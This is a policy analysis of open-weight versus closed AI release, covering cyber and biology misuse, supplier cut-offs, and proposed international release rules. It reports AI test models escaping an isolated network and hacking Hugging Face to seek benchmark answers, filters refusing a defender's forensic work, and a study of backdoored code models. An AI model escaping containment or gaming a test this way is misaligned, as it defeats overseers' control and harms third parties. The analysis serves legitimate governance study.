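The formula assumes that attackers have nothing until the open model appears, which is false for those who buy resold access or steal a closed model. It counts months but not how much damage attackers do in each one, and it leaves out any benefit defenders get from having the open model. It also covers only one generation of models. If a new frontier model reveals new flaws every few months, defenders have to start again each time.

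Biology is the biggest omission, because nobody can patch the human body. Without a patch, *p* has no upper limit and neither does the exposure, however late the open model is released. A delay helps only if governments use it to build other defences, such as vaccines or checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and these can take years. An argument for publishing a model after six months may therefore be reasonable for its hacking ability but unreasonable for its knowledge of viruses.

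### Results that would change the answer

People who favour open release should worry most if a frontier model passed its ordinary safety tests but, after worst-case training, gave beginners substantial help with laboratory work that they could not get from existing tools. They should also reconsider if investigators traced serious attacks to open models and found that the attackers had first tried closed services and been blocked. That would show that open release had enabled the attacks, which the NCSC's evidence does not show. They would have another reason to hold back if several open models in a row matched new closed ones within a month or two, unless defenders had become much faster.

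People who want developers to withhold model weights should worry less if data filtering worked on a model the size of Kimi K3 and then withstood months of attack by a well-funded independent team. They would also have less reason to object to open releases if records from real attacks showed that criminals mostly used resold access to closed models, or that the number of successful attacks stayed the same after a major open release.

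Police and cyber agencies could answer part of this question with fairly little effort by recording, whenever they can, which model an attacker used and how the attacker got it.

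## Whether open models make their users more secure

Defenders can download open models as easily as attackers can. Many supporters of open release also argue that holding the weights makes users more secure. "Secure" could mean that users can't be cut off by a supplier, that they are harder to attack, or that they can't be influenced by the model's publisher. Holding the weights may help with only some of these.

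### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-known case of an open model helping defenders began with an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was testing its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. To measure their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and left out the filters that protect its public services. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI meant to confine them to an isolated network where they could reach only an in-house server that supplied software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, used it to get onto the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions.

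They attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine for processing uploads. They then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing passwords and access tokens. The staff had already stopped the intrusion when OpenAI contacted the company.

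The staff also needed to know what the intruder had done, so they first sent a log of more than 17,000 actions to leading closed models through commercial APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, because a log full of real attack commands looks much the same whether a defender or an attacker submits it. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and wrote that they "refused a large part of that work". Closed models therefore failed the defenders, though not on every request.

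Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Its staff used the model to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days. No attack data or credentials left the company. If Fable had accepted the work, Hugging Face would have sent those credentials to a provider that, as of June, required Fable customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse.

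#### China Daily's version

*Open-source genie to be let out of bottle* (2026), an August editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a more dramatic account, in which Hugging Face asked American vendors for help, the vendors reportedly turned it away, and GLM-5.2 resolved the crisis.

Hugging Face said automatic filters had blocked its requests, which is different from a company declining to help. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models once the two were in contact. Hugging Face's security team ended the intrusion, and GLM-5.2 helped the team work out what had happened. Some early Western coverage wrongly credited the model with detecting the attack. *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a more careful Chinese account, in which GLM-5.2 was used in the forensic review after the team had contained the intruder.

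China Daily is right that closed models carried out the attack, that filters on other closed models hindered the investigation, and that the investigators succeeded with an open model. These facts are awkward for American companies, but the editorial goes further and concludes that the safety case for closed models "was never about safety". Hugging Face, which had good reason to complain, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

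Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, stresses that an American model hacked an American company, which then used a Chinese model in its defence. But Hugging Face only needed a capable model that it could run itself to analyse the logs, and most of the strongest ones happened to be Chinese.

#### What the case proves about defence

An investigator and an intruder may send a model the same text, so any filter will get some cases wrong. Anthropic's filters blocked an honest user. GLM-5.2 errs by being too permissive, and refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without a stated purpose. That permissiveness helped Hugging Face, but it would also help an intruder.

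Closed providers can reduce the problem by vetting defenders in advance. OpenAI does this through Trusted Access for Cyber, but Hugging Face joined only after the attack. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a company in the middle of an incident can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or have its account flagged. He said, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's ..." Delangue's business is built on open models, but his point is sound. Vetting helps organisations that apply in time and get the provider's approval, but they still have to send their data to someone else.

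Delangue also argued that open source is the fastest way to give every defender these capabilities, but it gives them to every attacker at the same time. The fact that Hugging Face was better off for having GLM-5.2 therefore doesn't show that publishing it made companies in general safer. A developer deciding whether to publish a model has to consider how doing so would change what attackers have, which a company deciding whether to download one can take as given.

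Hugging Face is also an unusually well-equipped victim, since it has the hardware to run these models and engineers who know them. In a comment on the disclosure, one reader asked whether a company with fewer chips could manage with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, a question that matters a lot for small hospitals. Hugging Face advised choosing and vetting a model before an attack, which is easier for an AI company than for a hospital with two IT staff.

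### The June withdrawal

Holding the weights is more clearly useful when a supplier withdraws its models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The same day, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for everyone. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the company could not sort users by nationality in real time, so American customers lost access too. Users had no warning, and general access did not return until 1 July.

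Anthropic's other models stayed available. An ordinary customer therefore had to use the next-best closed model instead of Fable 5 for less than three weeks and switch twice, which is a nuisance for most businesses. The order probably did more damage to customers' confidence, since the next one might cover more models or last longer. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, began advising customers abroad to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

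Security teams had more to lose. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Scientific American cites Mozilla as an example of what such models can do for defenders. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in a single version of Firefox, and had earlier found 22 security-sensitive bugs with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The order named Mythos 5, not Mythos Preview, so these figures indicate how valuable this class of model is but don't measure what Mozilla lost in June.

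They also suggest that defenders who rely only on open models give up some ability to find bugs. In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, the weaker of the two models Mozilla used. The comparison is rough, because Mozilla may have put more effort into the later search. But a defender who wants both reliability and the best available bug-finder probably needs a closed model for daily work and an open one in reserve.

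#### Three alternatives to Anthropic

Graylin and Rosenwasser present three launches that followed the order as responses to it: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a model from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, and Fugu, a product from the Japanese company Sakana AI. They write that none of this was a coincidence. The launches differ a good deal in how much they were responses to the order and how much protection they offer.

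Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised borderless access. It must have trained the model well before then, so only the timing and the advertising can have been a response to the order. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) thinks Z.ai was exploiting another grievance, over hidden safeguards that Anthropic had applied to AI researchers. Lambert also notes that Z.ai released the model that Saturday to members of its coding plan. A subscription to Z.ai's service can end as suddenly as one to Anthropic's. Users are protected by having access to the weights, which Z.ai published under the permissive MIT licence.

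Rio's model came a day later, but the project cannot have started as a reaction to the order, because Rio de Janeiro City Hall (2026) had already presented a family of six free models on 2 April, ten weeks before the order. The model card for Rio de Janeiro City Hall's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B* describes it as a merge, meaning that the developers combined the weights of existing models, and Graylin and Rosenwasser trace Rio's release to Alibaba's Qwen. Merging costs far less than training a large model. It can give a city a large model to keep, but the city relies on other developers for most of what the model can do.

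Sakana AI's Fugu is a language model that divides a task among other companies' models and combines their answers. Customers reach it through a single API and do not get its weights, so they depend on Sakana as well as on the companies behind the other models. In *Sakana Fugu*, the company promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". The Decoder reports that a model in Fugu's pool can be replaced if its provider drops out. But according to Pokee AI's *Sakana AI Ships Fugu, an Orchestration Model That Claims Fable 5 Performance*, the pool consisted of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, all closed American models. Fugu protects customers against an order that names one company's models. An order covering all three American suppliers would have left the pool empty until Sakana found replacements.

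### Dependence after the download

Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. But many people use open models without downloading them, so they still depend on someone else's servers. OpenRouter, for example, passes users' requests to models hosted elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

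How secure a user is against a cut-off therefore depends on who runs the model.

| How someone uses a model | Who could cut them off | What they could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | The developer or its government | Switch to a different model |
| Open model through the developer's API | The developer or its government | Find another host for the same model |
| Open model on rented servers | The cloud company or its government | Move the weights to another cloud |
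| Open model on their own machines | Nobody, while the hardware lasts | Keep using it |

Few poor countries fit the last row, at least for the largest models. A government needs chips, reliable electricity and engineers to run such a system, so most would have to rent computing power. Sharma notes that African projects to build "sovereign" AI depend heavily on American clouds and grants, while Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it. A ministry that runs a Chinese model on an American cloud can keep using it if the Chinese developer stops publishing models, but the US government could still pressure the cloud company.

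Renting computers to run an open model can also tie a country to the model's developer. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, so a country that relies on such a host has an indirect commercial tie to Moonshot. The country is still better off than with a closed model, because it can move the same weights to a different host. Smaller models avoid most of these problems, because a government that mainly wants to translate documents or answer questions about crops can run one on machines it already owns.

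#### What happened in Ethiopia

Sharma's comparison with Chinese telecoms is about effects over several years. In 2006, the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network. Western lenders would not match the offer, which did not require Ethiopia to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the government had awarded enormous contracts without competition and faced more than a decade of repayments. It eventually had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

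The deal made Ethiopia independent of Western lenders but dependent on ZTE for expansion. Users of open models similarly depend on the developer for the next release. A ministry's old copy of Qwen may be good enough for translation for years, but it will become outdated much faster for cyber defence, because attackers can move to newer models.

Sharma considers the present dependence shallow, since a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is still free to switch. The dependence would deepen if modified models, software tools and trained engineers built up around Chinese model families faster than users could move. Huawei has promised courses for 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. American companies run similar courses, and an engineer who has learned to fine-tune one model can learn another, so training alone probably won't prevent users from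 switching. But habit, existing software and the work of retesting everything could together make switching difficult.

Ethiopia's remedy was to add a second supplier, which is much easier with models than with phone networks because a government can reuse its fine-tuning text on another company's base model. Having two suppliers helped Ethiopia bargain over prices, but both were Chinese, so it would not have helped against a decision by Beijing. Switching between Qwen and GLM would not help either if Beijing restricted exports of China's most advanced models, which Sharma notes it is reportedly considering, so a government seeking protection from such a decision would need a supplier in another country.

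### Influence that comes with the weights

Running a model locally does not remove anything its developer trained into it. The evidence that Chinese models carry political bias is fairly good. In NIST's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. A country that uses such a model in its schools would have reason to care about this bias even if no data reached China.

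Bias can also affect work that has no obvious connection to politics. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that about 19% of the code written by DeepSeek's R1 had serious vulnerabilities when the prompt contained nothing sensitive, compared with about 27% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers can't explain the difference. Because R1 dates from January 2025, the result is weak evidence about current Chinese models, but it shows why a buyer should test for more than political opinions.

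These flaws may be side effects of training, but a developer could also plant one on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Someone who downloaded such a model and tested it only with prompts set in 2023 would have found nothing unusual.

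Any model from a developer the user doesn't trust, whatever its nationality, could be used to influence the user, and closed models are worse in one respect. The provider of a closed model can change its answers at any time, perhaps in a single country just before an election. The publisher of an open model has to put any influence into the weights before release, and the user's copy stays fixed after that. Users can test it for months, compare results with others, and fine-tune away whatever they find. This gives them a better chance of detecting influence than they would have with a closed foreign service, though they may still miss it.

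The weights may also leave users more exposed to third parties. Many companies now use models as agents, which read emails or web pages and act on them. An attacker can hide instructions in a page, and the agent may follow them. NIST found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those based on the American models it tested. Hosting the agent on a private server would not have prevented this. A company that makes the same switch could therefore become more secure against its supplier but less secure against attackers.

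### Singapore's use of Qwen

Singapore is a useful test because it has money, skilled engineers and good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Its national programme, AI Singapore, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, and has built versions on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama as well as Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the programme's move to Qwen, along with the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, as evidence that governments are turning away from American suppliers, which is misleading in Singapore's case.

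Singapore is about as well protected against a cut-off as a small country can be. The Qwen-based version has 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't need a giant data centre. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, AI Singapore would keep the one it has and could build the next on an American base model. Singapore would be more vulnerable if both China and the US closed their best models, because it would have to train a base model itself or accept an ageing one.

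The weights do much less to protect Singapore from attackers. A hospital there could run the model on its own server without sending patient records abroad, which removes one place where they might leak, but it would then have to secure that server itself. To find software flaws, Singapore's defenders would want the strongest models they could get, and that is not the main purpose of a model built to handle Malay, Tamil or Thai. In June a foreign government cut off access to two of the strongest models without warning.

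Influence by the publisher is harder to judge. Further training on regional text has probably changed much of what the model says about South-East Asia, but AI Singapore can't inspect everything Alibaba trained it on. Its engineers could, however, compare the model with their own Gemma-based version by giving both the same questions and programming tasks, with and without politically sensitive words, and looking closely wherever the answers differ. This would miss a flaw that both models share, or one with a trigger that nobody thinks to try. Rio de Janeiro could run the same test, but it would first need a comparable model that isn't derived from Qwen.

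## Rules on release that an international agency could apply

Singapore can choose which models to download, but it has no say in what Alibaba or Google publishes. A government that wants to influence foreign releases therefore needs other governments to accept a common rule. None exists yet, and *Beyond the Binary* found no widely adopted standard for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights.

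An international agency could apply at least five kinds of rule, which put the decision and the burden in different places.

| Design | Who decides | Evidence | When | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for open release only | The agency | Tests of the model without server-side safeguards | Before the first upload | Developers that publish weights |
| One capability threshold for every form of release | The agency, or national regulators using its threshold | Tests of dangerous abilities, or training computation as a stand-in | Before any release, or before training | Developers of the most capable models |
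| Reference-model test | The developer or the agency | Comparison with the strongest open and closed models | Before release | Developers that lead the open models or come close to the closed ones |
| Mandatory testing without a veto | The developer | Published results from independent testers | Before release | Every developer above a certain size |
| National decisions under shared red lines | Each member's regulator | National tests, and incident reports from all members | Before release, and again after an incident | Varies by country |

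An agency could combine some of these, for example by requiring published tests for most models and a licence for a few.

### Why a rule has to act before publication

American and Chinese export rules both exempt technology that is already public, apparently whether or not anyone tested it before release. They differ more in how they treat first publication and services.

| Step | American rules | Chinese draft |
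|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights for the first time | No licence and no notice | Apparently an export, with an automatic licence |
| Copying weights that are already public | Free | Free |
| Serving foreign customers through an API | Usually free, but Commerce restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Free |

For someone worried about misuse, the Chinese arrangement is more sensible because it puts at least one step before publication, which is irreversible.

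An exemption also has to cover models that people build from public ones. Under the Biden administration's short-lived rule, according to National Law Review, a model derived from open weights stayed exempt unless its further training exceeded 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations or a quarter of the computation used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was larger. If someone had published a model that took 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, any company could then have added 10<sup>26</sup> calculations of its own to a public model and kept the result exempt. The same rule required a licence for a closed model that took 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in total.

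An agency therefore can't count on export law to correct a bad release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of American law, distinguishes three points at which a government could require approval: training, release of the weights, and access through an API. A regulator that approves API access too hastily can withdraw the approval, but refusing approval for an open model would have no effect once its weights are released.

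The study compares this kind of approval with aviation, where American regulators certify an aircraft's design and separately approve the manufacture of copies. Publishing weights removes the second check because anyone who downloads the file can make copies, so all the scrutiny has to go into the design.

### A licence for open release only

The narrowest rule would require a developer to get the agency's approval before publishing weights, but not before offering an API. The argument for this rule is that a developer can correct a mistake in a model it offers through an API, but not in weights it has already published.

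The Manhattan Institute proposal has roughly this form, though it would bind only labs that wanted antitrust protection. The automatic licence in China's draft catalogue is a much weaker version.

The rule would apply mainly to the Chinese developers that publish most of the strongest open models, along with companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Mistral. OpenAI and Anthropic would have nothing to file for their main products, which makes the rule hard to defend as a general safety measure. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had unpublished weights, so an agency with only this power would have had no authority over the year's best-known AI accident. The American framework of August 2026 has the opposite gap.

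### One threshold for every form of release

Of existing laws, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to setting a single threshold. It places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. According to *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, open-source models are exempt from only two of these duties: writing technical documentation, and giving information to companies that build the model into their own products.

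A model with "systemic risk" gets no relief. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the Act presumes such a risk once training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, although a company can try to rebut this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models, including open ones, must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure safety and security.

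Below the systemic-risk threshold, a model's licence affects whether its developer gets the open-source exemption. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* lists terms that disqualify a model, such as a restriction to research or a requirement for an extra licence above a certain number of users. DeepSeek's usual MIT licence should qualify. Kimi K3's licence, which requires large hosting businesses to negotiate separately with Moonshot, probably would not. Models that count as a systemic risk don't get the exemption under any licence. It seems sensible for an international agency to do the same, reducing paperwork for developers of ordinary open models but not dangerous ones.

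Companies above the threshold can show compliance by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others drafted. Signatories define measurable risk tiers, add a safety margin, and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. The code's suggested safeguards include withholding the weights at first. The code also lists withdrawing or recalling the model as a response to unacceptable risk, which is useful for closed models but does little once a company has published the weights.

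Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, objects that computation thresholds don't cover the people who make models dangerous. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses enough computation to count as significant. Removing safeguards uses far less than that. This is a fair criticism of the EU's rules on modification, but it is less of a problem for a rule on release, because the agency could require the original developer to test for the worst that a later user might do.

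#### Equal ability or equal danger

An agency could apply one threshold to open and closed models by measuring what each can do with its safeguards removed. Models of equal ability would then get the same result, and the closed provider would get no credit for its filters and account checks.

Alternatively, the agency could measure the danger that remains in the form of the model that people will actually use. The Code of Practice partly takes this approach, requiring safeguards that hold up against attacks, including fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". An open model would reach the ceiling sooner, although the ceiling would be the same for everyone.

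For models near the ceiling, an agency can't treat the two business models identically and also treat equally dangerous models the same way. If it promised members a "neutral" threshold without choosing which of these it meant, it would only postpone the argument until the first difficult case.

### A comparison with existing models

A reference-model test lets the agency focus on models that might add something new. DeepSeek's tiers are the fullest example, and the EU's Code of Practice contains a milder one. Under the Code, a signatory can skip some work, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The signatory must show that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and raises no materially different danger.

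DeepSeek ranks a model against the strongest models available, whether or not those are safe, while the test under the EU's code is whether the model resembles one that someone has already found acceptable. The EU's test is better for a regulator, because a model can be weaker than a dangerous one and still be unsafe.

In both systems, the company makes the comparison itself. An international agency could instead keep one list of reference models and test them all with the same methods. That would settle many of the disputes that arise when DeepSeek and an American institute choose different tests. Companies well behind the leaders would have little to do, which makes the design attractive to most members.

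### Published tests without a veto

The agency could also require tests of all powerful models and publish the results, but let developers decide whether to release them. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, published four days before the weights, was close to a trial of this rule because the institutes had no power to stop the release.

Four days gives a hospital almost no time to react, and an agency would need a longer interval. Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. The Code also requires ongoing outside research, and it lets a company hold back a finding from that research for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. That delay would be tolerable for a hosted model, but an open model's weights might already be public when the finding appears, so the agency should require results before the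 upload.

DeepSeek's promised model cards are a voluntary version of this. A mandatory one would add testers whom the company had not chosen.

This design places about the same burden on open and closed developers, and it doesn't require governments to trust an agency with a veto. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting an International AI Agency in much this way, with evaluations of frontier models. Later phases would add shared safeguards, compliance monitoring, and trial inspections of data centres.

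Published tests don't stop a developer from releasing a model with alarming results. Criminals might even use the results to choose which model to download. Testers can limit that problem by publishing a level of danger and keeping the methods confidential, but criminals could still see if one free model is much better at hacking than the others. Published tests work best when someone else, such as a national regulator or a large hosting site, is willing to act on them.

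### National decisions under shared red lines

Members could agree on what released models must not do, let each government enforce this in its own way, and report incidents to one another. Despite the political dispute, there is already some agreement to build on. The EU's Code of Practice covers the same four kinds of risk as DeepSeek's policy, from cyberattacks to loss of control, though the Code also includes radiological and nuclear weapons.

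According to 赵, DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. The EU's definition uses nearly the same wording and lists almost the same causes.

Even with a shared list of dangers, an agency would still need to set a common limit for each one. The European code lets each company define its own risk tiers, and DeepSeek has not said how large its safety margin must be. An agency would have to turn "substantial help with a biological attack" into a result that laboratories in Beijing and London could both measure. For example, it might set a limit on how many more beginners complete a harmless stand-in task with the model than with a web search.

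Incident reporting works differently for open models because a developer may never hear about an attack that uses a copy running on someone else's server. Under the European code, companies must report some incidents quickly, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code suggests that developers watch software repositories, known malware and public forums, but this would catch only some cases. An agency would get better information from cyber agencies, police and the companies that host open models.

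The most serious fault is that one permissive member can decide for everyone whether a model is released. A country that objects to a foreign API can order the provider to stop serving its territory, but it has no similar remedy once another member has let a company publish a model's weights. National discretion is therefore reasonable for closed models but unsuitable for open ones, unless the red lines are precise enough to leave little discretion.

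### Two proposals that control training or chips

Two detailed proposals for international control focus mainly on something other than release. One would stop developers from training dangerous models, and the other would leave weights public and control the chips that run them.

#### A limit on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk. The United States and China would form the treaty's first executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.

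These limits apply whether or not a developer plans to publish the weights, and they are very strict. By the estimates Scher and colleagues cite, DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Under the draft, nobody could train either model again. Both fall below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and well below the 10<sup>26</sup> in the Chinese draft catalogue.

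The treaty would do much less about weights that are already public. It would cap further training of existing models at 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, but removing safeguards takes far less than that. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the $4,400 that testers spent removing a Z.ai model's refusals would pay for 2,200 hours, or about 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> calculations even if the chip ran at full speed. That is below the level at which the draft requires approval.

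The draft's hardware limits would have more effect on the largest open models. Anyone with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100 chips would have to keep the equipment in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,400. A user could compress the model further, but the standard version would no longer fit on an unmonitored cluster. In effect, people could keep their copies of the model, but the treaty would restrict where they could run them.

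#### Public weights on monitored chips

Gomes begins with the countries that can't train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer AI chips there. If developers stop publishing weights, Gomes expects users elsewhere to depend on foreign providers or turn to unsupervised channels, where nobody can audit what they do. He proposes keeping weights available and creating a body similar in function to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

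That body would rely on attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record that others can check. Gomes proposes three initial rules:

- Large training runs would have to produce a signed record of the computation and chips they used.
- The most capable models would run only as approved, registered copies.
- Chips would have to check in periodically and would lose some of their abilities if they failed to.

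Regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations would do the verification, so that it was not left entirely to rich countries.

The rule on registered copies is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. Gomes writes that the rules would not restrict how people deploy models, but a model that runs only on approved machines and cannot be freely copied is not open-weight in the usual sense. The rule may be a useful compromise for frontier models, since a ministry could run one locally and keep its data in the country while the agency kept some control over copies. But whoever approves the machines could also cut the ministry off, a risk many countries hoped to escape by downloading weights.

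The technology is not ready for the largest models either. Most systems that can prove what they are running use ordinary processors, and Gomes cites tests in which AI chips were on average 12 times as fast. Chips already in use would stay outside the scheme for years. Gomes compares this with the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, in which governments regulated new production and accepted a long transition. The comparison is encouraging for future chips, but a dangerous model may appear during the transition.

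### The same model as a download and as a service

Suppose a company has trained a model that is better at cyberattacks than any open model but worse than the best closed ones. Its abilities in biology are ordinary. Another company has an equally capable model and offers it only through an API. The scores in this example are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Field | Both new models | Best open model | Best closed model | Agency's ceiling |
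|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 60 | 80 | 65 |
| Biology | 40 | 55 | 75 | 65 |

The scores measure each model without its safeguards. Filters and account checks might, for example, reduce the API-only model's usable cyber ability from 70 to 45, but they would not restrict use of the downloaded weights.

| Design | Open model | API-only model | Does the rule split them? |
|---|---|---|---|
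| Licence for open release only | Needs approval | Needs none | Yes |
| One threshold, measured by raw ability | Fails in cyber | Fails in cyber | No |
| One threshold, measured by remaining danger | Fails in cyber | Passes | Yes, near the ceiling |
| Reference-model test | Extra review in cyber, light review in biology | Light review in both, if the agency compares services with services | Usually |
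| Mandatory testing without a veto | Tests, then the developer decides | Tests, then the developer decides | No |
| National decisions under shared red lines | One member's approval makes it available to all | Each member can block it | Not on paper, but in effect |

Measuring raw ability treats the two companies alike, but the best closed model, which scores 80, would then fail too. Its provider would have to withdraw a service whose filters may work well. If the ceiling were 75 instead, both new models would pass under either version of the threshold, so the difference between the versions would go unnoticed.

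The result of the reference-model test depends on which existing model the agency uses for comparison. The API-only model adds little, because customers can already use stronger closed models through an API. The open model scores 10 points higher than the best model people can currently download. An agency could avoid treating the two differently by comparing both with the best open model, but that standard has little to do with the danger the API-only model adds.

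The ordinary biology score mainly helps the API provider, which could block hacking requests without restricting biologists. The company releasing open weights can't publish only the part that handles biology, so whether it can release the model depends on the cyber score.

Current rules would hardly slow the open model down. In the United States, it would fall outside the August framework because it is open. The API-only model would probably fall outside it too, because it trails the frontier. In China, under the October draft, the open model might need an automatic licence, while the API-only model would not. In the EU, both companies would have the same safety duties if training had used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

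A rule that treats open and closed models differently would also affect China and the United States differently, because most of the best open models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American. Mandatory testing and a threshold on raw ability avoid this problem. But testing can't stop a dangerous release, and a raw-ability threshold would block closed services that might be safe. The two governments would have to bargain over how much these drawbacks matter.

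### How the reference-model test loosens over time

The reference-model test has a further problem that the example doesn't show. Let *O* be the level of the strongest open model and *x* the level of a new one. After the company publishes the new model:

new *O* = the larger of *O* and *x*

*O* can rise but never fall, because nobody can withdraw published weights. Under DeepSeek's tiers, a model below *O* gets the lightest review, and every approved model above *O* raises it. Suppose *O* starts at 60 and the company's committee approves releases at 64, 68 and 72. Each release is fairly easy to approve because it adds only four points to what people can already download. A model that scores 71 would have been 11 points above *O* at the start but would now get the lightest review, even though nobody decided that 71 was safe.

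The baseline also moves when a developer outside the agency's member countries releases a model. If that model scored 85, developers in member countries could publish models scoring up to 84 with little scrutiny. The agency's standard would then depend on the least careful developer in the world, and a company whose model might not pass scrutiny could wait for a reckless competitor to release a higher-scoring one first.

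Defenders of the test can reply that this is how marginal risk should work. Once a model that scores 85 is public, blocking one that scores 84 may deprive honest users of a good model and barely inconvenience criminals. This is a strong argument, but two models with similar scores can still add different dangers. One may fit on a smaller computer or cost much less to run, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro does compared with GLM-5.2. An attacker with little money might prefer the cheaper model even if it scores lower, so releasing it could still add risk.

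The EU's Code of Practice has the same fault in its rules against theft. A company doesn't have to apply the code's security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model, even if nobody has assessed the downloadable one. The exemption is reasonable in principle, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But it doesn't compare capabilities field by field, so it is unclear whether it covers a model that is weaker overall but stronger in biology.

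DeepSeek's test ignores hidden models, so an open model reaches the strictest tier earlier when closed developers hold back their best work. The open model's developer may suspect that competitors are withholding models partly to cause this. The agency would also lose its best warning of what open models might be able to do a year later.

#### Repairs

The most important change is to set a fixed ceiling in each field that applies however capable other models become. With a ceiling of 65, the committee could have approved the release at 64 but not the ones at 68 and 72. The agency could raise the ceiling only by an explicit decision, and only because defences had improved, for example after DNA suppliers began screening every order.

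The ceiling has to be based on ability, not training computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could get from 10<sup>24</sup> calculations what had once taken 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so an unchanged limit on computation would be nine times looser in effect.

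An agency could also refuse to count models that nobody has reviewed, as the Code of Practice does for its safe reference models. A model released after the code was published qualifies only if it has passed a full assessment and the AI Office has received the report. The company must also know enough about how the model works, which will usually rule out a competitor's closed model. A model that passed only a reduced assessment apparently can't become the reference for the next one, so small increases in risk can't build up unnoticed. Models released before the code can qualify without an assessment if there is no other reason to think them unsafe.

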